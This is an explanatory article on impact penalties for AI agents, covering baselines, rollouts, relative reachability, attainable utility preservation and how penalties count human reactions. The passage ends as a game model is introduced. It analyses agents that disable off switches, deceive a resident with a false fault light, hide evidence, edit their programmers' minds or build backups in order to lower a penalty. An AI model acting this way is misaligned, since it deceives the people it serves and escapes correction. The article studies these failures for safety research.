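# Impact penalties for AI agents and effects that pass through human reactions

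## What is an impact penalty, and what is the agent's conduct compared with?

An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score the more it changes the world. Researchers proposed it to reduce side effects, which are changes the agent makes while pursuing its goal that the goal doesn't require. The setting is usually reinforcement learning, where a designer writes a reward function that gives the agent a number at each step, and the agent learns whatever conduct collects the most reward. Anything the reward function leaves out doesn't affect the reward, so the agent will sacrifice it for even a tiny gain.

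*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave what became the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short a socket or dent a wall, and it may not be feasible to list everything it could damage. Amodei and colleagues also argued that the unlisted changes should be expected to be bad on average, because the present state of the room may already reflect what people prefer, and a disturbance tends to move it away from that.

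Impact penalties rest on the hope that an agent can be told to "change little" without the full account of what people consider bad that "do nothing bad" would require. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, argues that words like "bad" and "important" depend on many details of what humans want, whereas "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training. A list of forbidden effects may also become inadequate as an agent grows more capable and finds harmful things to do that nobody listed. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who led much of the work on the subject, called the approach "minimalistic value alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The agent might not do exactly what people want, but it would at least avoid catastrophe.

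### The objective with a penalty in it

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea as

$$U = u - \mu R.$$

$U$ is the quantity that the AI maximises. The function $u$ is its ordinary goal, such as filtering spam or making paperclips. $R$ measures how much the AI alters the world, and the number $\mu$ sets how heavily that counts against success at the goal. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted $u$ to have an upper bound that the AI could approach without much difficulty, and $R$ to have none. Without a bound on $u$, more paperclips could always outweigh more disruption. Suppose that $u$ runs from 0 to 1, that $\mu$ is 0.1, and that $u$ and $R$ are both 0 if the AI does nothing. Then no plan with an $R$ above 10 can score higher than doing nothing.

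Armstrong and Levinstein chose to have $R$ compare the world with one in which the AI never starts. To make that comparison well defined, they imagined that the AI starts only if a signal gets through a wire, which runs through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. $X$ is the signal's arrival, and $\neg X$ ("not-X") is its failure to arrive. The AI has low impact if the probable course of the world given $X$ is not too different from its probable course given $\neg X$. They included the gas because probabilities "given $\neg X$" make sense only if $\neg X$ could happen. The chance of $\neg X$ should still be very small, since people who build an AI mean to use it.

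One of their candidates for $R$ uses an enormous list of measurements: the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and millions or billions more. If $V_w$ stands for the values of all these variables in a possible world $w$, then

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

In words, look for the combination of readings whose probability the AI's presence shifts the most, and charge the AI for that shift. The hope is that no AI could take over the world without disturbing at least some of the readings. (This $R$ cannot exceed 1, because it is a difference between two probabilities. That fits badly with the demand for an unbounded penalty, and $\mu$ would have to be large relative to the range of $u$ to make up for it.)

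The obvious way to set $\mu$ is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI makes some progress on $u$. Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that this was safe, because a designer might lower $\mu$ a million times with no result and then, on the next step, jump past the useful range into the dangerous one. Krakovna described the same procedure to AXRP with a similar caveat. Her group had found a wide range of workable values in one small test world, but she did not know whether the same would hold in more complex environments.

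### Three baselines

The wire and the gas belong to a thought experiment. Later researchers kept the form of the objective and moved it into reinforcement learning, where they could run it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two choices that a designer can make separately. The baseline is the state of the world with which the actual one is compared. The deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference between them into a number. At each step $t$ the agent then receives

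$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state for the same moment, $d$ is the deviation measure, and $\beta$ does the job of $\mu$. Because the penalty is a price and not a ban, the agent can still do things that its task requires. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs, and the reward for the omelette outweighs the charge. Walking through a vase saves only a few seconds, and the charge outweighs that.

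An example shows how the three usual baselines differ. A robot starts work at noon in a room with a vase on a table, a box by the wall and a lit candle. In its first step it sets the vase on the floor to clear a path, and in its second it carries the box across the room. After the second step, the baselines give the following comparisons.

| Baseline | The comparison | The baseline room | What the robot pays for now |
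|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, $s_0$ | The world as it was when the agent began | Vase on the table, box by the wall, candle at full height | The vase, the box and the shorter candle |
| Initial inaction, $s_2^{(0)}$ | The world as it would be now had the agent done nothing from the start | Vase on the table, box by the wall, candle burnt down a little | The vase and the box |
| Stepwise inaction, $s_2^{(1)}$ | The world as it would be now had the agent done nothing in place of its last action | Vase on the floor, box by the wall, candle burnt down a little | The box (it paid for the vase one step earlier) |

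The starting-state baseline is the simplest and the worst. Amodei and colleagues called a version of it "very naive" because an agent penalized this way resists every change, including natural changes and those made by other people. It would have a reason to blow out the candle, for example. Researchers call this incentive interference.

Neither inaction baseline penalizes the agent for the candle. The initial one, however, keeps penalizing it for the vase for as long as the vase stays on the floor. This gives the agent a reason to put the vase back, which is harmless here, but the same incentive can lead an agent to undo the result that people wanted from it (offsetting). *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. This baseline penalizes the effect of each action once and never penalizes inaction. Krakovna's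 group favoured the stepwise version in 2018, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommended the initial version because a stepwise comparison gives the agent no reason to repair a harm it has already set in motion. A year later Krakovna told AXRP that she found all the current proposals unsatisfying.

An inaction baseline also needs a definition of doing nothing. Most of the experiments take place in gridworlds, toy environments in which the agent moves one square at a time and can choose a "no-op", an action that does nothing. Inaction is harder to define outside them. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot that stops dead while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues considered an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so the baseline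 at every moment is a crashed car, and the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. They suggested a baseline such as "follow the road", but conceded that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. Whichever baseline is chosen, it describes what would happen by default, which need not be safe or good.

### Effects that arrive late

The stepwise baseline misses delayed consequences. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase reaches the ground, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it. The vase is therefore broken in the baseline too, and the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

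The usual fix is the inaction rollout. After each action, the penalty compares two forecasts, one starting from the state the action produced and the other from the baseline state. Both assume that the agent does nothing from then on. The vase hits the pavement in the first forecast but stays on the windowsill in the second, so the agent is penalized as soon as it lets go of the vase.

Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later time, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a weighted average over the whole future. If $V_x(s)$ is some quantity that the deviation measure tracks, for example how easily the agent could get from state $s$ to state $x$, its rollout value is

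$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\!\left(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\right).$$

The symbol $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ stands for the state $k$ steps later if the agent does nothing from time $t$ on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later states less weight, and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights add up to one. The penalty compares $RV_x$ for the actual state with $RV_x$ for the baseline state. Computing it requires a model that can predict what the world does when the agent does nothing, and in the 2018 experiments the agent had a perfect one.

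### Two ways to measure the difference

Once the designer has chosen a baseline, the crudest measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get from the actual state back to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. If the task requires breaking an egg, for example, the agent can then set the kitchen on fire without increasing its penalty.

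Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues put in its place, looks at every state the agent could still get to. Reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

This $R$ has nothing to do with the $R$ of Armstrong and Levinstein. $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ if it follows the policy (the rule of conduct) $\pi$. $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over chance events, $\max_\pi$ picks the policy with the best result, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach again has a reachability of 0. The deviation measure is the average loss over all states:

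$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; z) - R(s_t; z)\big).$$

The sum runs over all $n$ states $z$. As before, $s_t$ is the actual state and $s'_t$ is the baseline state. Taking the larger of 0 and the difference removes gains, so only lost options count.

Suppose a room has 100 possible states. The vase is whole in 50 of them, and each of those 50 has a reachability of 0.95 as long as nobody breaks the vase. Breaking it permanently reduces all 50 reachabilities to zero, so the penalty is 50 × 0.95 / 100, or 0.475. In a room with two vases, each whole in half the states independently of the other, breaking one makes half the states unreachable and breaking both makes three quarters unreachable. The penalty therefore grows with the damage, but less than proportionally.

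Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box to one side, or it can take a shorter route that wedges the box in a corner. Neither route allows a return to the exact starting arrangement, because the agent ends up on the far side of the box. The crude measure therefore did not distinguish between the routes. With all three baselines, agents using that measure wedged the box in the corner, while agents using relative reachability pushed it aside.

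Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ alongside its real one, and the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and pursued $R_i$ as well as possible afterwards, and $\varnothing$ is the no-op. The sum measures how much the action changes the agent's power to achieve the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing at this step, so the formula already includes the stepwise baseline. Turner and colleagues then divide by a scale, the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, multiply by a weight $\lambda$, and subtract the result from the task reward.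 The division makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret. In their test worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve nothing on any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore 1 and the net reward is $1-\lambda$, which is why no agent with $\lambda$ above 1 finished its task that way.

The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble anything a person wants. Turner and colleagues drew thirty goals at random by default, and found that as few as five could be enough. They explain this by the overlap between goals. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often also protect the goals that matter to people.

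Unlike relative reachability, this measure penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that hides to avoid being shut down keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. In 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues using the initial inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the off switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. However, penalizing all change also obstructs improvements.

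The off switch also shows why rollouts matter. $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ assumes that the agent does nothing for one step and then resumes pursuing $R_i$ as well as it can, which may include disabling the switch. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the one-step formula gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, but a comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the discount factor used in their experiments. Their agent without rollouts failed the off-switch test. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses the measure as a starting point. It restates the measure as a distance from a baseline action, allows other scoring functions in place of the $Q$ values, and adjusts $\lambda$ during operation to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

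### Can the measure do without human values?

Both formulas deliberately leave out what people value. A penalty is most useful when the attempt to teach an agent human values has failed, and a penalty that relied on the same teaching would fail at the same time. Turner hoped for a safeguard that would work "without assuming anything about the objective", a phrase that the blog post *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* quotes and doubts.

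Krakovna also came to doubt that an impact measure could be both free of values and useful. She told AXRP that building one was probably impossible, and credited the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah argues that three requirements conflict: the penalty should not depend on human values, it should rule out every catastrophe, and it should leave the agent able to do useful work. A flat penalty of 2 for anything except inaction, on a task worth at most 1, meets the first two requirements, but the agent never acts. For the agent to do useful work, the penalty has to distinguish acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, and it is hard to see how it could do that by physical size. Krakovna mentioned an example from Stuart Armstrong, which she was lukewarm about, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the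 loss matters if the water was special in some way, and only human preferences distinguish the two cases.

Defenders can answer that real catastrophes, unlike spilt water, destroy people's ability to get what they want afterwards, whatever that is. Nobody has proved that the three demands conflict. The success with random goals is some evidence for the defenders, but it is weaker than it looks, because the designer of a gridworld has already decided what exists, such as a crate, a vase, a switch or a person. Someone has to make that decision for the real world, where no agent can put every air molecule back in its place. Amodei and colleagues noted that the choice of description could determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant or as constantly changing. Krakovna expected human preferences to enter here, through the features the agent uses to describe the world and perhaps through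 weights on the options people care about most. She still saw some use in a separate penalty, because people could inspect it more easily than one large learned reward.

### When there are people in the room

If the robot's owner walks in at step three, she finds her vase on the floor, decides it isn't safe there and locks it in a cupboard. If the robot had stood still since noon, she would have found the vase on the table and put flowers in it. The difference between the actual world and the initial inaction baseline now includes a locked cupboard and missing flowers, although the robot touched neither the cupboard nor the flowers. These are human-mediated effects, which occur because a person responds to what the agent did or did not do.

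Armstrong and Levinstein found such effects on both sides of their comparison. Given $X$, the fact that the AI had done anything might "get reported, passed on, commented upon", and affect economic policy or the future of AI development. There may then be no safe value of $\mu$, because the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact. Given $\neg X$, the designers would see their machine fail to start, question their estimate of the odds and probably try again, so the baseline includes human reactions too. Part of Armstrong and Levinstein's answer was to seal the AI in a box so that nobody could see whether it was running.

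That hides the AI's existence, but it doesn't address reactions to the AI's work, some of which are the purpose of the work. An example on Arbital describes an agent told to paint all cars pink. People should be free to notice that their cars are pink, and the penalty should not give the agent a reason to obscure their vision. But if the designer exempts every consequence of the paint job, the exemption also covers paint made of self-replicating machines. Turner and colleagues said that the stepwise baseline "aims to allow for the response of other agents", including people. A rollout can forecast the owner's trip to the cupboard just as it forecasts a vase falling from a window. The subtraction that follows treats both as differences between two worlds, without marking the trip as her decision.

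## How does an inaction baseline treat what people do?

An inaction baseline compares a forecast of the world if the agent acts with a forecast if it does nothing, and both include what people do. A person may do something whether or not the agent acts, because it acted, or because it did nothing. Subtracting one forecast from the other gives a different result in each case. The following invented example includes all three.

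A robot has the task of tidying a kitchen. The resident has sushi in the fridge and will eat it for lunch whatever the robot does. If the robot tidies, she can see what is on her shelves, and she will probably throw out some old jars. If it stands idle all morning, she will probably decide that it is broken and call a technician. Let the penalty be the sum, over these three events, of the difference that the robot makes to their probability. (The tidying itself would add to the penalty, but the numbers are simpler without it.)

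| What the resident does | Probability if the robot tidies | Probability if it does nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats the sushi | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Discards old jars | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Calls a technician | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The penalty is 1.4. Almost two thirds of it comes from a phone call that she never makes if the robot does its job.

### What people would do anyway

Inaction baselines do best in the sushi gridworld, which Krakovna and colleagues built for the 2018 paper. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action of the agent, and a hungry person at the end of the belt eats it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can take either of two equally long routes, one that goes left and then down without touching the dish, and one that passes through the sushi's square and pushes the dish off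 the belt.

Scores are averaged over 20 training runs, where 1 means the agent left the sushi alone and 0 means it took the sushi away. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Both routes gave the same reward, so it had no reason to avoid the sushi or seek it out. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline.

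Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. The starting state still has the sushi, so a starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for losing all those states unless it stops the person from eating. In the inaction baseline the person has eaten too, so the agent gets no penalty for those states. A badly chosen penalty weight can't explain the failure of the starting-state baseline, since the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one that scored best. Because the two routes are equally long, even a slight penalty determines which one the agent takes.

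The crude measure, which tracks only how hard it would be to return to the baseline state, did not cause interference in the experiment even with the starting-state baseline, but this result means little. No sequence of moves can put the dish back at the start of the belt with the agent in its old place, so the measure stays at its maximum whatever the agent does. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the results for DeepMind's safety research blog, likens it to a fixed penalty for moving. Krakovna told AXRP that the result was an artefact of the gridworld and that she would have expected the measure to cause interference.

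The problem also affects methods other than impact penalties. Shah and colleagues had proposed inferring what to protect from the state in which the agent finds the world, assuming that people have already arranged it to their liking. Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to interfere too whenever the world changes by itself. For example, the agent might keep the dish on the belt because someone arranged for it to be there, even though she did so in order to eat it.

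### A definition of interference

For some time, the sushi example was the only explanation of "interference". Krakovna told AXRP that she found the idea hard to describe exactly, and that the examples came before the definition. Krakovna and colleagues defined it in their 2020 paper, which argues that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do other things in the same environment. They therefore give the agent an auxiliary reward, a bonus on top of the task reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable.

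To test for interference, remove the task reward so that only the auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$ is left. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right],$$

the total discounted bonus that the agent expects to collect from the starting state $s_0$ on. Let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The bonus creates an interference incentive if some other policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ has $W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$. In words, an agent that nobody has given a task should find nothing better to do than nothing. If it can gain by going around and taking people's food away, the bonus is faulty.

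The simplest version of the bonus fails this test. Each future task $i$ consists of reaching one goal state, and if the agent needs $N_i(s)$ steps to get there from state $s$, the task is worth $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$. The agent collects the average over all tasks, weighted by $F(i)$, the probability of task $i$. Now take a world with only two states. In state 0 a sandwich is on a plate, and in state 1 somebody has eaten it. By default the world moves from 0 to 1 and never returns, but the agent can keep it in state 0. From there it could still reach either state, while from state 1 it can reach only state 1. Working through the sums, the agent gains by guarding the sandwich whenever

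$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, it will guard the sandwich unless future tasks call for an empty plate at least a hundred times as often as they call for a sandwich. (The sandwich is an illustration; the paper has only the two states.)

The repair adds a reference agent, which starts each future task from the state the world would be in if the real agent had always followed the baseline policy. The real agent receives the bonus for a task only once both agents have reached the goal. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the task is worth $\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$. In a deterministic world, one without chance events, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline.

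A short proof shows that it removes interference in such a world. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, a longer wait reduces the reward, so $\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$ can never exceed $\gamma^{n'}$. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so $n$ equals $n'$ and it gets the full $\gamma^{n'}$ on every task at every moment. No other policy can get more. In the restaurant, the reference agent has let the diner eat and can't complete any task that involves the sushi, so the real agent gets no reward for saving it.

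The experiment in the 2020 paper is stricter than the earlier one because the route that disturbs the sushi is now longer, so an agent has to give up time to interfere. An agent with the bonus interfered in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. When the values of future tasks were estimated by a small neural network rather than calculated exactly, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

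### A person who might walk in

The proof covers only deterministic worlds, and human behavior isn't deterministic. On AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. The agent should let her eat if she comes and leave the sushi intact if she doesn't. It gets this wrong if its baseline averages over what might have happened. Suppose she is standing in the doorway, and the agent compares its situation with baseline runs in which she again has only a 10% chance of coming. In nine out of ten of those runs, the sushi survives and the reference agent can use it. The agent therefore snatches the dish, because that keeps nine tenths of the bonus for every sushi task, while letting her eat loses all of it.

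The agent needs a comparison with the particular course of events in which she was going to come. This is possible in a simulation, where a single number, the random seed, determines all chance events, and the designer can run the baseline with the same seed. Krakovna and colleagues proposed refining the definition in this way, but did not see how to do this in practice outside a simulation. Krakovna said on AXRP that she had no satisfying answer and would like others to find one.

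Fixing the seed also doesn't always settle whether the person "was going to walk in". That phrase makes sense if her visit has nothing to do with the agent. But she may come because she heard the robot moving about, and then, with the same seed, she walks in only in the world where the robot moves.

The definition has a second limit, even when nothing happens by chance, because it considers an agent that has no task. If tidying the kitchen earns nothing, the robot does best by standing still, as the proof shows. Once tidying earns something, the robot has a reason to leave the baseline, and the proof no longer applies. The penalty is then lowest for ways of tidying that leave the resident behaving as she would have in an untidy kitchen. For example, the robot could reduce its penalty by 0.5 by pushing the old jars to the back of the shelf, where she won't notice them.

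### What people do because the agent acted

Under the initial inaction baseline, which compares the outcome with a world where the robot never acted, the jars count as an effect of the robot. As Krakovna told AXRP, "any difference from that world is considered to be caused by the agent."

Small reactions count too. Arbital lists some effects of an AI curing cancer: people notice that they are well, hospitals lose income, and the world's population rises above what it would have been. Even noticing can add to the penalty. If the description of the world includes what people know, then once the resident sees her kitchen tidy, every state in which she has never seen it tidy becomes unreachable. Relative reachability counts that as a loss of options, like breaking a vase.

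The stepwise baseline without rollouts, by contrast, never penalizes the agent for a human reaction that comes at least one step after the action that caused it. Suppose the robot lines up the jars at step 5 and the resident comes home at step 50. At step 5, the penalty compares a shelf with the jars in line to a shelf without, and nobody has reacted to either. At step 50, it compares what the robot does at that moment with doing nothing at that moment. The jars are in line in both cases, and she throws them out with a probability of 0.6 in both, so her reaction adds nothing to the penalty. The baseline misses other delayed effects in the same way, such as a vase breaking after it falls from a high-rise, so the omission does not reflect respect for her decision.

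Inaction rollouts bring the reaction back into the penalty at step 5, when the two forecasts part. How much of it comes back depends on how soon people react. In the weighted average that Krakovna and colleagues use, a lasting change that begins $k$ steps after the action has a total weight of

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{j=k}^{\infty}\gamma^j = \gamma^k.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reaction that starts after 10 steps counts for 90% of its full size, one that starts after 100 steps for 37%, and one that starts after 500 steps for less than 1%. This penalty therefore gives an agent little reason to avoid causing reactions that start late. Turner and colleagues' comparison at a single moment counts a lasting reaction in full if it has begun by that moment.

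Rollouts also require a forecast of what the person will do. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues computed rollouts with a shortcut that works only in deterministic environments, so they had no stepwise results of their own for the off-switch test. The forecast also assumes that the agent does nothing after its one action, so the person in it responds to a robot that has stopped in the middle of its work. If the robot takes a pan off the shelf and holds it over the table, the forecast may contain a resident who walks in, finds a motionless machine holding a pan, and unplugs it. The robot is still penalized for her alarm, even though she won't react this way if it carries on working.

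### Holding people to the baseline

If an agent pays for people's reactions, it can save by preventing them. Arbital takes this to its conclusion with an AGI, an artificial general intelligence, whose programmers tell it to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. Its penalty for a policy $\pi_k$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert (o \mid \pi_0) - (o \mid \pi_k) \big\rVert,$$

the expected distance between the outcome $o$ under that policy and the outcome under $\pi_0$, the policy of doing nothing. The programmers are part of the outcome. Had the AGI done nothing, they would be puzzling over a silent machine, whereas after a cure they celebrate, publish and think of the next task. The AGI can close this gap by editing its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle. Arbital calls this a stasis incentive (later work on the same tendency calls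 it clinginess). In a still more extreme version, the AGI spreads across galaxies to hold everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the state that it would have been in.

One objection is that rewriting someone's mind is a very large change to the world, so a penalty that counts it should discourage the plan and might steer the agent towards having less influence on people, as the designers wanted. Whether this works depends on what the deviation measure records. Editing the programmers lowers the penalty if the measure records only what they do, but if it also records what goes on in their heads, the edit itself adds a penalty that must be weighed against that reduction. The edit is a single event, while the reactions it prevents would go on producing differences for years, so a measure that adds up differences over a long future tends to favour preventing the reactions.

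The gridworld experiments don't help decide this, because nobody in the environments of the 2018 and 2020 papers responds to the agent. The diner in Sushi, for example, eats whatever arrives. Passing the Sushi test shows that an agent will leave alone what people were going to do anyway, but not how it will act after its work has provoked someone.

### What people do because the agent did nothing

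In the baseline that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, the AI fails to start. This baseline already includes a human reaction, because the designers would doubt their estimate of the odds and probably try again. *humans get different counterfactuals*, a blog post their paper refers to, suggests a way to calm the designers.

The post proposes to send the "on" signal through two stages. The first lets it through 99% of the time. The second, which is the event $X$ of the original scheme, lets it through with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny. If the signal doesn't arrive, the designers can't tell which stage blocked it, but they can work out the odds:

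$$P(\text{first stage} \mid \text{signal blocked}) \approx 1 - 100\,\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the designers will be about 99.99% sure that the first stage failed. A fault that occurs once in a hundred attempts gives them no reason to doubt what they believe about the world, and it is common enough that they can agree beforehand not to restart the machine at once. The scheme only requires that the designers not know which stage failed. The AI still takes the second-stage failure as its baseline, and in that world people behave as they planned to after an ordinary fault.

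This makes the first reaction calmer, but people still want what they built the machine for. Their agreement not to restart it would have to last until the time at which the penalty is measured, which is perhaps fifty years later for one of the penalties that Armstrong and Levinstein considered. People who wanted their spam filtered or their cancer cured will have tried something else by then.

The baseline depends on what people would try if the agent did nothing. If they would restart the same agent a day later, the baseline world includes nearly everything the agent does, one day late. Measured at any later date, the agent's impact is then close to zero, however much it changes the world. If they would conclude that the design doesn't work and build a different one, the agent has to predict what that successor would do. The successor may also use an inaction baseline, which brings in a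 third machine, and so on. The series presumably ends with a machine of a quite different kind. Nobody has checked that this machine is safe, yet the penalty gives the first agent a reason to keep the world close to what that machine would have produced.

### Two agents that each count for nothing

Arbital describes a sharper form of the problem and credits it to Armstrong. Two AGIs share a task, and if either fails to do its part, the other does the whole task. Each calculates that if it did nothing, the other would do almost exactly the same work in its place. Each therefore estimates its own impact as near zero, though their combined impact may be very large. Similarly, if a human colleague would do the job whenever the agent does nothing, the agent's calculated share of the result is also zero.

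An agent might even arrange this for itself. In Arbital's version, it builds a backup during its first task. The backup doesn't register as an extra effect, because the agent and its backup together carry out the same steps the agent would have taken alone. When the second task arrives, both regard themselves as harmless. A designer could require the agent to count the later consequences of building the backup. But the agent would then be minimizing its impact over several tasks at once, which gives it a reason to arrange other things in advance, such as influencing its programmers to give it less consequential tasks.

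Armstrong and Levinstein thought they could deal with the combined impact of several AIs by making each one indifferent to whether the others exist. Each AI would calculate its impact as though the others were switched off, so it couldn't discount an effect because another AI would have caused it anyway. They called this a patch, not a solution in principle, and another part of the same paper suggests why. There, they deliberately use the same indifference to get a large effect from two low-impact AIs. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and one AI supplies the x-coordinate for aiming a laser while the other supplies the y-coordinate. Each assumes that the other is off, in which case the laser would miss and its own contribution would change nothing. Both supply their coordinates, and the laser deflects the asteroid. Indifference therefore doesn't prevent actions that would each have little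 impact alone from having a large impact together.

### The robot and the technician

In these cases, the response to idleness makes an agent's impact look smaller than it is. In the kitchen, it makes the impact look larger, and the robot can exploit this. Suppose tidying earns 1 and the penalty has a weight of 1. Standing idle earns 0. Tidying earns $1 - 1.4 = -0.4$, so an honest robot does nothing. But if the robot tidies and then switches on a fault light, so that the resident still calls the technician with probability 0.9, the difference of 0.9 disappears and the robot earns $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If it also hides the jars, it earns the full 1. At this weight, every plan that tidies the kitchen and earns more than doing nothing involves deceiving or obstructing the resident.

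A lower weight would make honest tidying worthwhile, but the robot would still do better with the fault light. With a weight of 0.5, it scores 0.3 without the light and 0.75 with it.

The stepwise baseline with rollouts doesn't remove this penalty either. At each step, both forecasts assume that the robot stays idle afterwards, so a call that the resident would make in either case cancels out. But the call becomes less likely as the kitchen gets cleaner. Suppose the chance of a call would be 0.9 if the robot never started, and 0.7, 0.3 or 0 if it stopped for good after one, two or three rounds of tidying. The penalties for the three rounds are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9, the same total as before.

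A designer could instead remove the call from the baseline by assuming that the resident ignores an idle robot. That lowers the penalty to 0.5, but it replaces a forecast with an assumption, and someone then has to decide which other reactions to leave out. The two-stage signal comes closer to changing the forecast itself. If the resident knows that the robot fails to start on one morning in a hundred for a harmless reason, and she can't tell this apart from a breakdown, she may well wait until the next day. If her chance of calling fell to 0.2, the penalty would be 0.7 and the fault light would reduce it by only 0.2. She would still call by the end of the week if the robot stayed idle.

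## Should an agent be charged for what people choose to do in response?

The robot in the kitchen gained by deceiving the resident because her phone call counted toward its penalty. A designer might leave her decisions out of the penalty and count only what the robot causes directly. Alex Turner, lead author of *Conservative Agency*, worked out such a rule in 2018, a year before that paper. The rule removes the agent's reason to restrain people, but Turner found that it also gives the agent a reason to use them.

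Turner came to the question through whitelisting, his earlier proposal in which the designer lists acceptable kinds of change and penalizes the agent for all others. The penalty applied no matter who made the change, so the agent had a reason to enforce the list on everybody. Clinginess is this incentive to stop other people from having effects for which the agent is penalized.

Turner illustrated the difficulty with a forest fire. A man might light it himself, deliberately talk a friend into lighting it, unintentionally provoke somebody into lighting it, or start a longer chain of events that ends with a stranger lighting it. Most people would blame him less in each successive case. Turner suspected this is because nobody can foresee much of what follows from an action. If the man had known every consequence, in each case he chose a world with the fire over a world without it. An agent that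 predicts very well, and is penalized for everything it could have foreseen, would have to guard against the actions of everyone it can influence. Turner thought this happens partly because impact penalties treat people as objects, like vases. So he modelled people as players in a game who make their own choices.

### A game with two players

The model is a stochastic game $\langle I, S, A, P, g\rangle$, a game that proceeds in steps and whose state depends on what the players do. The players in $I$ are a human $H$, who can stand for everyone else in the world, and a machine $M$. Each state in $S$ includes a record of earlier moves, so each player knows what the other has done. $A$ gives the actions open to each player in a given state at a given step, which always include the no-op $\varnothing$. $P$ determines the next state, and $g$ determines the payoffs.

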